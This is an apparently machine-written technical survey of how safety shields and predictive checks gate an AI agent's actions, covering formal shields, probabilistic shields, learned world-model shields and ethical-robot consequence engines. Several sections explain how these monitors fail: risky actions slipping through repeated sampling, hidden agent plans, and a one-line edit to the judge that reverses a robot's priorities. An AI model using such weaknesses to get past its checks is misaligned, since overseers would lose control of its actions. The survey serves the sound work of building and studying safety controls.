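# Checking an AI agent's imagined futures before it acts

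## What it means to check an agent's imagined futures

Some artificial agents predict what an action would lead to before they take it. A game-playing program works through possible replies before it moves, a robot may compute where a push will send an object, and a language model that operates a computer can write down what it expects a command to do. Several safety methods compare the predicted future with a rule and block the action if that future breaks the rule. These methods come from control engineering, reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) and, more recently, work on language models. Each field has its own vocabulary, so a small example will help define the terms.

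*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes a car that must drive along a straight road to the edge of a cliff as quickly as it can without going over. The paper uses this task to test latent shielding, a gate that relies on a learned model of the road. The agent is the program that drives the car. At each of 20 time steps, it receives the state, which here is the car's distance to the edge and its speed, and chooses an action, which is an acceleration between −1 and 1. Negative values brake, and the car cannot reverse. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions.

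Training pushes the policy towards a higher reward. In this task the reward at each step is $1 - x_t/x_0$, where $x_t$ is the distance left and $x_0$ is the distance at the start, so the car earns nothing on the start line and nearly 1 per step beside the drop. Going over the drop carries a penalty of 5. The task also has a constraint, which is a condition that must hold at every step whatever the reward. Here the constraint is that the car has not fallen off. Because the reward is higher nearer the drop, training pushes the car towards the one place where it can break the constraint.

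A world model is a program or trained network that predicts what follows from an action. Given a car's state ("four units from the edge, speed two") and an action ("brake"), it returns the next distance and speed. Repeatedly feeding the prediction back in with another action produces a rollout, which is one imagined trajectory. The number of steps in a rollout is its horizon, which He and colleagues set to six for the car. Their car also has sticky controls, which means that at each step it has a fixed chance (0.1 in one version, 0.5 in another) of repeating the last action instead of taking the new one. The same action can therefore lead to several futures, and a single rollout may miss a bad one.

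Learned world models usually compress what the agent has observed into a latent state, a compact internal code, and predict the next code rather than distances and speeds. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), cautions that this code need not match the physical situation. A model that only has to predict reward can give two histories similar codes even when they differ in a detail on which safety depends.

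### Why one step is not enough

For example, suppose the action can be −1, 0 or 1, and that each step adds the action to the car's speed and then moves the car by that speed. The car is 4 units from the edge at speed 2. If it accelerates, its speed rises to 3 and it ends the step 1 unit from the edge, still on the road. Full braking on the next step only reduces the speed to 2, which carries the car past the edge. The car breaks the constraint on the second step, but this was already unavoidable after the first.

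An action that violates no safety constraint now can lead to a state from which no later action avoids failure. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control and gives the example of a car that speeds up towards stopped traffic. The paper applies the same point to a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. Advice to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but a few minutes later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. The safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start. In this case the predictor has to cover a person's behaviour as well as the machine's, which is much harder than predicting the motion of a car.

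### The four parts of a check

Every check of this kind has a proposer, a predictor, a judge and a fallback. The proposer, normally the agent's policy, suggests a candidate action. The predictor takes that candidate and the current state and returns one or more rollouts. The judge compares the rollouts with the constraint and gives a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a probability of harm or a list of broken rules. The verdict goes to the gate, where the candidate either takes effect or is blocked. If the verdict is bad, the fallback supplies another action. The world then advances one step, and the cycle repeats from the new state.

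*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the whole loop in about twenty lines of code. A policy proposes an action, a world model predicts the next ten steps, and a verifier scores the risk. The program substitutes a safe action if there is a definite violation, sends the decision to a human if the score is uncertain, and otherwise executes the proposed action. It logs both the proposed and executed actions so that a later reader can see where the check intervened.

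Designs differ in how they fill the four places. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) simulates a set of candidates, discards those whose predicted trajectory breaks the safety condition at any step, and picks the most useful of the rest. If none survives, its fallback is to defer. For language-model agents, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, describe a forecast with three components: whether the future is risky, which constraints it would violate, and a written reason. Their gate sends a rejected action back to the agent for revision and checks the revised version too. They also study a looser arrangement without a gate, in which the agent receives the forecast as advice and decides how to use it, with no veto over its actions.

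In control engineering, one component often serves as both predictor and judge. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety filter by its fallback policy, its monitor and its intervention scheme (the rule for overriding an action). The monitors in this tutorial evaluate a function whose sign at a given state shows whether the system can still stay safe from there. The function is computed in advance, and that computation accounts for the imagined futures, so the monitors don't simulate any at the moment of action.

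### Where an agent tries things out

In all these designs, the predictions can be made only for the check. Many agents also try out actions as part of their own decision-making, in what we call the workspace. MuZero, a program that learns its own model of a game, builds a search tree of possible moves and plays the move its search visited most. Thinker, an agent design by Chung and co-workers, takes imaginary steps in a learned model before each real one. A language model may write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem, before giving an answer or a command.

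An agent's workspace is appealing to use for a safety check because the agent has already made the predictions, and they relate to what it is considering. An outside forecast might concern something the agent would never do. But a judge that relies on the workspace sees only what the agent put there.

### Four kinds of check

Forecasting what follows from an action requires an assumption about what the agent will do next, and safety checks differ most in that assumption. In the earlier example, the car is 4 units from the edge at speed 2, and the candidate action here is to coast. After one step the car is 2 units from the edge, still at speed 2. If it then brakes twice, it stops with 1 unit to spare, but if it accelerates, it goes over. Whether coasting counts as safe therefore depends on the action assumed to come next.

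A plan-reading check looks in the agent's own workspace for the actions it plans to take after the proposed one. If the workspace records "coast, brake, brake", coasting passes the check. This works as long as the agent follows the recorded plan, but even a record that accurately reflects the agent's current plan can differ from what it later does. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that MuZero searches afresh at every step, so its next search may favour a different move from the one it had planned for that step.

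A policy-conditioned check does not need a record. It runs the agent's own policy inside a world model, giving the policy the predicted state (2 units, speed 2) and observing which action it outputs. The gate allows coasting if the policy then brakes and blocks it if the policy accelerates. The car gate from He and colleagues works this way. Chung and colleagues call this a simulation-based approach and contrast it with reading the agent's inner state. The check requires access to the policy, and the agent must behave in the simulated world as it would in the real one.

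A recoverability check does not depend on what the agent intends. Coasting passes because braking would still stop the car, whether or not the agent plans to brake. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues formally defines a set of states as safe if every state in it satisfies the constraint and, from each one, some sequence of controls keeps the system inside the set. They distinguish this from a set that the system never leaves under one particular controller, which is the control-theory version of the policy-conditioned idea.

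The gate can safely let a car coast towards a cliff while there is still room to brake, even though the agent might never choose to brake, because the gate also checks the next action. If the agent then tries to accelerate, the gate blocks the action and the fallback policy brakes. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues report depends on repeating this check at every step. The system has to start inside the safe set, and the filter has to reject every action that fails the monitor. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a result of this type for any task policy. Such a check depends on an accurate model, a fallback that works, and a gate that the agent cannot bypass.

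An all-continuations check passes an action only if everything the agent could do afterwards is safe. It blocks coasting, because the car could accelerate next. Over a horizon of two steps, only braking passes, because it leaves the car 3 units from the edge at speed 1, where even full acceleration on the next step would not take it over. Over three steps, braking fails too. With the six-step horizon that He and colleagues used, the check would reject every action of a car parked 10 units from the edge, including staying parked, since five accelerations in a row would take it over. A check this strict doesn't require trusting the agent or having a gate at the next step, but it is practical only where the agent's remaining options are narrow, as with a car whose engine is off.

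Recoverability requires that *some* continuation is safe, and the all-continuations check requires that *every* one is. The other two checks require that one particular continuation is safe, either the one the agent wrote down or the one its policy would produce. If that one is safe, then a safe continuation exists, so recoverability is the most permissive of the four checks when they use the same model and horizon. Recoverability and the all-continuations check need no information about the agent's plan. Designs can also mix the requirements. Bajcsy and Fisac want an AI system to have a safe continuation available for any conceivable behaviour of the person it deals with, which combines recoverability for the machine's actions with the worst case for the human's.

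### Checking an action and training on imagined mistakes

In safety work, developers can also train an agent on imagined rollouts so that it proposes fewer bad actions. This is easy to confuse with a check, which stops a bad action after the agent has proposed it. For example, a driving agent that has gone over a cliff thousands of times in simulation may learn to brake early. The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes planning with a model, where the agent uses the model while it acts, from learning from imagination, where the finished policy may never use the model again. Such a policy can still repeat errors it learned from the model.

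If training on imagined mistakes leaves a gap, nothing checks the actions that training failed to cover. A gate does check them, and it works even for an agent that was trained without safety in mind, though it requires extra computation at every step. The two methods are easy to combine. He and colleagues give their agent a negative reward whenever the gate has to intervene, so over time the policy proposes fewer actions that need stopping.

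### Craik's small-scale model

The idea behind these checks predates AI agents. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking works by modelling. A person translates outside events into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into events. Craik noted that people can design a bridge in their heads and know that it will bear a train, without building a series of bridges to see which collapse. Similarly, the designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank. An organism with a small-scale model of the world and "of its own possible actions" could try out alternatives, choose the best and meet emergencies in a "fuller, safer, and more competent manner". Craik offered this as a hypothesis about brains, and he acknowledged that any working model differs from the thing it imitates and so is bound to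 break down somewhere.

In Craik's account, a single organism does the imagining, the judging and the acting. A safety check moves the judging from the agent to an outside mechanism, which can use only the information that reaches it. With MuZero, the check can inspect the search tree. Chung and colleagues also studied networks that have no world model or planning algorithm but behave as though they plan. If those networks do hold plans, the plans are in their hidden activations, the numbers that pass between layers, where no one can read them directly. A language model's chain of thought may contain only part of the reasoning that leads to its next command. Does the check still protect when the agent does not show its whole plan?

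## Shields computed from a known model of the environment

A recoverability check works even when the agent's plan is hidden, but it needs a model of the environment. In the simplest case, the designers already have a correct model and can compute in advance, for every situation, which actions leave a way to stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. The paper calls the gate a shield.

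### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn the cheapest way to run the heater. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear.

The designers first write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The tank never runs dry if $G(\text{level} > 0)$ holds. The rule for closing the valve is

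$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

If the valve is open now and closed one step later, it must stay closed for two more steps. This kind of shield enforces only safety rules, for which every violation becomes final after a finite number of steps. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the tank is full at some point" is not, because the tank could always be filled later. An algorithm turns the rules into an automaton, which follows events step by step and enters an error state when they break a rule.

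Next, the designers describe the environment with an abstraction, a simplified model of what can happen. For the tank, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second. The abstraction leaves out probabilities and heating costs. It can be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank might do.

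The automaton and the abstraction together define a game between two players. At each turn the environment picks any event that the abstraction permits, and then the system picks an action. The environment wins if the automaton ever enters its error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states. A standard algorithm then finds the winning region $W$, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. If $g$ is the current game state, $l$ the latest observation and $\delta$ the function that gives the next state, the shield allows the actions

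$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\}$$

The tank's shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws any water.

### A grid worked by hand

The same calculation fits on paper for a robot that shares five cells with a driverless cart:

```
A  B  C
   D  E
```

Cell A is a dead end that opens only onto B. At each turn, first the cart and then the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. They must never share a cell. The abstraction allows the cart any of these moves, so the shield must keep the robot safe even if the cart chases it.

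Just after the robot has acted, there are 20 possible positions with the robot and the cart in different cells. The first pass removes the 10 in which they are in neighbouring cells, because the cart could drive into the robot. The second pass removes two more, with the robot in A and the cart in C or D, because the cart can move to B and trap the robot. The third pass removes the position with the robot in A and the cart in E. From there the cart can move to C, and the robot can then only stay in A or move to B, both of which lead to positions already removed. A fourth pass removes nothing. The winning region is the remaining seven positions: four with the robot and cart diagonally opposite each other in the square, and three with the cart in A and the robot in C, D or E.

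Now suppose the robot is in B, the cart is in E, and it is the robot's turn.

| Robot's action | What the cart could do next | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in B | Approach, but the robot can move to the opposite corner | Allowed |
| Move to C | Drive into C | Removed |
| Move to D | Drive into D | Removed |
| Move to A | Go to C, then B, and trap the robot | Removed |

If the cart is in A and the robot is in E, the shield removes nothing. Moving into the dead end takes the robot further from the cart, and a robot that stays there would not be hit until the cart's third move. A check that simulated only two moves of the cart would allow the robot to enter the dead end. The winning region isn't limited to a fixed number of moves, because the passes continue until nothing changes.

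### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield works with a policy that will not be trained further, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then executes the first safe action on the list, or picks a different, safe action if all of them are unsafe.

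When a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designers can either punish the agent for proposing that action or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Punishment does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, and giving the agent the replacement's reward leaves it no reason to avoid them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training in both cases.

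### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that if the environment behaves as the abstraction permits, no sequence of actions that passes the shield breaks the rule, and the shield always leaves at least one action. Minimal interference means that the shield removes an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction and the events so far could then produce a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. The proofs treat the agent as a black box, which makes shields attractive for agents with hidden plans.

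The guarantee holds only if the observations are correct, the abstraction covers everything the environment can do, and the safety rule captures what the designers care about. If the environment does something the abstraction leaves out, the construction treats the system as having won the game from then on. Every action then leads to a "winning" state, so the shield blocks nothing instead of becoming more cautious.

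In the experiments, a robot in a 9×9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps, and a robot in a 15×9 grid had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards. In the larger grid, only a shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. In a simulation of driving around a block, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shielded submarine always surfaced before its oxygen ran out and scored about as well as an unshielded one. In the water tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner.

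These conditions favoured the shield because the grid abstractions were exact and the Seaquest shield read depth and oxygen from the simulator's state, while the agent saw only the screen. The experiments show that a correct shield need not slow learning, but they did not test a shield whose model is wrong.

### Allowing a small chance of harm

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation with any probability, however small. On a slippery floor it might leave no action at all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Let $v(a)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after action $a$, and let $v_{\min}$ be that value for the safest action. The shield allows $a$ if

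$$\delta \cdot v(a) \leq v_{\min}$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With $\delta = 0.5$, if the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. With $\delta = 1$ it allows only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a move.

They tested this on Pac-Man, where the agent must avoid the ghosts. They learned how ghosts move by watching them in small mazes, then used model checking, an exhaustive calculation over a model's states, to find the risk of each action over the next ten steps. They kept the horizon short because errors in the learned ghost model accumulate, and because the probability of being caught over an unlimited horizon is often 1. They left the dots that Pac-Man collects out of the model, which cut it from about $10^{50}$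 states to $10^{12}$ in one maze. The largest shield still took nearly six hours to compute on one processor core. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze and ghosts | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Score without shield | Score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17×6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17×10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
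| 27×25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield often saved Pac-Man, but with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon was too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of runs completed from 16% to 71%.

This shield compares the risks of actions on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. It limits the extra risk of each action but not the total, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still lead to a violation with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three 10% risks, of which only the last is unavoidable. Taking either of the optional risks raises the calculated risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so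 a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both. An agent that takes all three risks has a 27.1% chance of failure.

Heck and colleagues also prove that a shield cannot always enforce an overall limit without blocking some agents that respect it. Suppose the limit is a 50% chance of a crash. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal door. An agent that would choose the fatal door in only one room crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both rooms always crashes. Whether the shield should allow the fatal door in one room therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield allows the fatal door in both rooms, it is unsafe, and if it blocks that door in either room, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

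The agent's plan therefore matters again once the rule allows some risk. If the rule allows none, the problem disappears, and the classical shield is safe and interferes as little as possible. For other limits, Heck and colleagues propose a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the branches that did not happen, and an optimistic one, which assumes the best. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as the classical shield. The optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and it does not guarantee that risk stays within the limit. They also build shields that start strict and allow more actions based on the agent's record, after checking that the total risk stays within the limit. These are safe and much more permissive, but they can require a large record.

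### Looking ahead inside the game program

Many environments have no written abstraction but do have a program that runs them. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) use the Atari emulator as the world model. They wrote 43 safety properties for Atari games, such as not losing a life or not overheating the gun in Assault, and tested seven trained agents from 30 starting points per game. All seven agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 properties held for every agent. Some of the violated properties were easy to satisfy. For example, every agent let the gun in Assault overheat, which an agent can prevent by stopping firing in time.

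The bounded prescience shield runs the emulator forward $H$ steps before each action. It tries the agent's own choices first, and if these lead to a violation, it backtracks and tries others until it finds a safe path. It then allows the action the agent most prefers among those that begin a safe path. If no safe path exists, the shield returns control to the agent's original policy. The paper's introduction describes a stricter test in which every path must be safe, but the formal definition requires only one, so the shield checks recoverability over a fixed horizon.

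With a horizon of five steps and no further training, the shield made two agents, DQN and IQN, satisfy all the properties that depend only on recent actions. For 26 of the 43 properties with DQN and 21 with IQN, every run was unsafe with or without the shield. In Bowling, the ball misses all the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, far beyond any horizon the shield could search. An Atari console has 18 actions, so a five-step search can require up to $18^5$ (about 1.9 million) paths, and each further step multiplies that by 18. The search is usually much shorter because most states have a safe path that is easy to find.

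Unlike the winning region, a safe path of five steps does not guarantee a safe sixth step, so the shield can allow an action that leads to a dead end just past its horizon. The method also depends on Atari games being deterministic after the start, which means each sequence of actions has only one future to check.

### Robots that simulate harm to others

In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield, with Blum and Liu, applied a similar loop to harm that a robot could prevent. They gave a robot a "consequence engine" that simulates the robot's possible next actions together with the movements of others nearby. In the general design, described in Robohub's *Ethical robots*, the engine tests each action in an internal model and blocks the unsafe ones, and the robot's ordinary controller chooses among the rest.

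In the main trial, the robot is heading for a goal when a second robot, which stands in for a person, moves towards a hole. According to Elektor Magazine, the simulation shows that going left would take the first robot to its goal and going right would block the second robot's path. An added rule ranks saving the person above everything else, including the first robot's own safety, so it goes right. *On internal models part 2* (Winfield, 2014) shows a run with two robots in danger, in which the rescuing robot dithers and saves neither. The rule doesn't rank one person above another, and a robot that chooses afresh at each cycle may keep switching between them. The robot can therefore fail even when every prediction is accurate, because nothing makes it commit to one rescue.

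*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* examined how much the good behaviour depends on the scoring. In this experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two humanoid robots in an arena with two buttons, one correct and one wrong. The first robot stood in for a person who did not know which button was correct. The second knew, and could go to either button, point to either button or do nothing. About once a second it simulated all five options, on the assumption that the person would follow its pointing. It scored each predicted outcome for the person with

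$$q_h = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d_h - 0.25)}}$$

where $d_h$ is the person's predicted distance from the wrong button. It calculated a score $q_e$ for itself in the same way. The robot behaved as intended when its total score was $q_h$: it waved and pointed whenever the person headed for the wrong button.

Changing one line of code so that the total was $q_e$ made the robot ignore the person and go to the correct button itself. Changing the line to $-q_h$ made it point the person away from the correct button. The paper shows only three repetitions of each case, but the result follows from the design. The predictor is equally useful for helping and harming, so safety depends entirely on the judge, and anyone who can edit the judge can reverse the robot's priorities. Formal verification can confirm that a particular version has the intended priorities, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*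 (2015) did for a model of the consequence engine, but it does not cover altered copies. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that preventing it is a task for governance backed by legislation.

### Shields without an exact model

All these methods need a reliable model of whatever affects safety, and designers seldom have one outside games and simple machines. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields have also seen little use mainly because of a lack of accessible tools that connect the computation of shields to standard training software. Without such tools, a team needs expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering work to build the models. The paper extends Tempest, a program that computes shields, to provide that connection and adds ready-made models for Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds. This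 reduces the work, but someone still has to model any new environment.

Other recent work does not require exact probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each known probability with a set of possible ones, for example "between 5% and 10%", and require safety for every value in the set. They estimate the sets from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. They also prove that their shield admits every policy that is safe in this sense. Heck and colleagues prove that, under their own definitions, no shield with an overall risk limit can admit every safe policy, so if both proofs are right, the two papers must define the problem differently.

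*RECREG* (2026) offers two methods that don't require a given model. One estimates the environment's behaviour from data and checks a limited number of steps ahead while the agent runs. The other uses no model and trains a safety critic, a network that directly estimates the probability of a later violation. *ProSh* (2025) also uses a critic, and its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, which is a particular concern early in training. Its theory mainly covers deterministic environments. For Atari games, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned world model, simulates a limited number of steps in it and uses critics to estimate the danger beyond those steps.

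## Shields that use a learned world model

Most environments have neither a written abstraction nor an emulator that a shield could run. Latent shielding, a method from He et al., therefore has the agent learn the model from experience. The designers only have to supply a labelling function that reports, after each real step, whether the agent has just broken the rule. He et al. built the method on Dreamer, which already trains its policy inside a learned world model, so the shield could use the same model.

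### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, a design that Danijar Hafner and colleagues proposed in 2019. It represents a situation by two sets of numbers. The first, $h_t$, is a memory that a network computes from the previous step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The second, $z_t$, covers what the memory leaves uncertain, and the model samples it from a probability distribution. If the agent has a new observation $o_t$, an encoder supplies the distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$. Without one, a transition predictor supplies $p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$, a guess from memory alone.

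Training makes these two distributions more similar. Once the guess is close to what the encoder would have produced, the model can run without observations by feeding each guess and the next action into the next memory. Other networks turn the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ into a predicted reward and a predicted observation. The memory matters even for the car on the cliff road, whose observations contain only distance and speed. Its sticky controls sometimes repeat the previous action, so a good prediction depends on what that action was.

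He et al. added a network that labels each latent state as safe or unsafe. They trained it on the real labels, together with the rest of the model. The loss gives extra weight to violations, presumably because they are rare.

### From rollouts to a verdict

When the agent proposes an action, the shield goes through these steps:

1. It applies the action to the current latent state and samples the next one.
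2. The agent's own policy then picks the following action, the shield adds a little random noise to it, and the rollout continues in this way up to the horizon (two steps for the grid tasks, six for the car).
3. The rollout counts as unsafe if the labelling network flags any state in it.
4. After $N$ rollouts, the shield blocks the action if the unsafe share exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

After blocking an action, the shield tries others until it finds one with a safe rollout. If it finds none, the agent takes a random action, which is a weak fallback for the situations where a good one matters most.

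Latent shielding is a policy-conditioned check. It samples the paths that the policy is likely to take, whereas the bounded prescience shield may have to search every path. The noise widens the sample a little. The policy reads latent states in both imagined and real environments, so its input is nearly the same kind in each, except that $z_t$ comes from the predictor in imagination and from the encoder in the real environment.

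### What twenty samples can detect

For the grid tasks, He and colleagues list $N = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$. Three unsafe rollouts out of 20 are exactly 15%, which does not exceed the threshold, so the shield acts at four. Suppose the world model is perfect and an action leads to a violation with probability $p$. The action then passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k} p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

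For the car they list $N = 10$ with the same threshold, so two unsafe rollouts are enough to block.

| True risk of the action | Passes with 20 rollouts | Passes with 10 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 91% |
| 10% | 87% | 74% |
| 20% | 41% | 38% |
| 30% | 11% | 15% |
| 40% | 2% | 5% |

An action with a 10% risk is below the threshold, but with 20 rollouts the shield wrongly blocks it 13% of the time. An action with a 20% risk is above the threshold, but the shield still lets it through 41% of the time. With 200 rollouts, the shield would let it through about 4% of the time.

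The shield draws new rollouts at every step, so risky actions get several chances to pass. If the agent proposes actions with a 20% risk at five successive steps, the probability that at least one passes is 93%. The search for a replacement has the same weakness. The grid offers four other actions to try, and if each carries a 20% risk and has to pass the same test, the probability that at least one passes is 88%.

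These figures depend on settings that the paper reports inconsistently. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues describe 20 samples for the car and a grid threshold that falls from 0.5 to 0.125 during training. At 0.125, the shield intervenes when at least three of the 20 rollouts are unsafe, so an action with a 20% risk gets through 21% of the time.

### Why the shield starts late

At the start of training, the labelling network's output is arbitrary. If it happened to label every state unsafe, the shield would keep the agent from exploring. The model would then never get the data that could correct the labels.

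He and colleagues therefore use a "shield introduction schedule", which leaves the shield off until the labelling error is no longer falling quickly. On the grids, the shield was off for the first 10 episodes, ran in every third episode until the 20th and in every second until the 30th, and then stayed on. For the car, it started after 60 episodes, the first 50 of which used random actions. Over the first 100 episodes on one grid, five agents with a schedule consistently earned more reward than five without one.

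The shield learns to recognize violations from examples, so the agent has to commit some. He and colleagues accept these violations as necessary unless the designers can train the model beforehand. The method therefore suits simulators, or machines whose mistakes do little harm, better than a real car driving near a cliff.

### Results on the grids and the cliff

In the grid tasks, the agent sees a small image and moves towards black targets while avoiding red squares. An episode lasts 500 steps. One version keeps the same grid throughout, and the other generates new grids. For each method, He et al. trained five agents from different random seeds and averaged the results.

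| Task | Violations per test episode, shielded | Same, unshielded | Training violations, shielded | Same, unshielded | Test reward, shielded | Same, unshielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 0.30 | 2.25 | 1,262 | 2,306 | 15,067 | 13,148 |
| Generated grids | 4.50 | 33.7 | 14,018 | 15,309 | 8,084 | 6,825 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 58.2 | 90.0 | 8.57 | 10.76 |
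| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.18 | 0.54 | 91.8 | 157.6 | 8.10 | 6.63 |

On both kinds of grid, the shielded agents broke the rule about one-seventh as often at test time and earned more reward. During training, the shield gave much weaker protection on the generated grids, where shielded agents committed only 8% fewer violations than unshielded ones. That difference could be chance, because the standard deviation among the unshielded agents was 4,686.

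On the milder cliff task, neither the shielded nor the unshielded cars went over the cliff at test time, so the shield prevented no violations. The shielded cars earned less reward, although the difference is smaller than the spread of about 3 within each group. With stickier controls, the shielded cars earned more reward and had fewer violations, but the standard deviations of the violation counts exceed the averages.

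The comparison also combines two changes. The shielded agents had a gate, and they received a punishment whenever the gate intervened or a violation occurred. The punishment alone might account for part of the improvement.

He and colleagues also tested a bounded prescience shield with access to the true simulator. Its agents never broke the rule on either kind of grid, in training or testing, but they scored only 1,938 on the generated grids. Their world model also predicted less well, and He and colleagues suggest one reason is that an agent that never enters red squares has little data about them. On the stickier cliff, this shield sampled 1,024 trajectories per step and still allowed 0.22 violations per episode. The learned shield did about as well with at most 20 trajectories per step.

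### A critic for what lies beyond the rollout

A horizon of two or six steps is short. Suppose a robot can look two cells ahead and steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. By the time the vat comes into view, the robot can't get off. Longer rollouts would help, but errors in a learned model accumulate with every imagined step.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses safety critics to detect danger that lies beyond the end of a simulated rollout. These networks estimate the cost the agent will incur if it keeps following its own policy from a given state. Each rollout covers 15 steps, and two critics then score its final state. The shield uses the lower estimate because overestimates would make it block too many actions.

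They also replace the search for another action with a trained fallback, a second policy that learns inside the world model to minimise the expected cost and ignores the reward. A network predicts this cost instead of a safe/unsafe label. The cost is zero in a safe state and a constant $C$ in a violation. If the network cannot identify which of several frames contains the crash, it can spread the cost over them.

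A rollout passes if its total cost satisfies

$$\text{cost} < \gamma^{T-1} \cdot C$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts later costs, and $T$ is the extended horizon of 30 steps, about two seconds of an Atari game. A violation at step $t$ has a discounted cost of $\gamma^{t-1} C$, which is at least the threshold up to step 30 and below it after that.

Because the critic returns an average over possible futures, the formula catches a crash that is nearly certain but can miss one that is less likely. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024), which extends the method to continuous control, uses $\gamma = 0.997$ and $C = 10$, giving a threshold of 9.17. If the agent has an even chance of crashing soon after the rollout ends, an accurate critic returns about 5, and the rollout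 passes.

### What the guarantee assumes

Goodall and Belardinelli call a state acceptable if the agent's policy avoids violations over the next $n$ steps with probability at least $1 - \Delta$. They set $\Delta = 0.1$, which allows a 10% risk. The shield estimates the probability from $m = 512$ rollouts and adds an error margin of $\varepsilon = 0.09$, so 99% of the rollouts must pass and at most five may fail. Even with a perfect model, an action with a true risk of 2% would pass only about 6% of the time. The shield is therefore far stricter than its nominal tolerance, and stricter than latent shielding with 20 samples.

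The guarantee states that, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. For a learned model it has two conditions. The first concerns the number of rollouts:

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Second, in every state, the model's predicted distribution over next states must be within $\varepsilon/n$ of the true one in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

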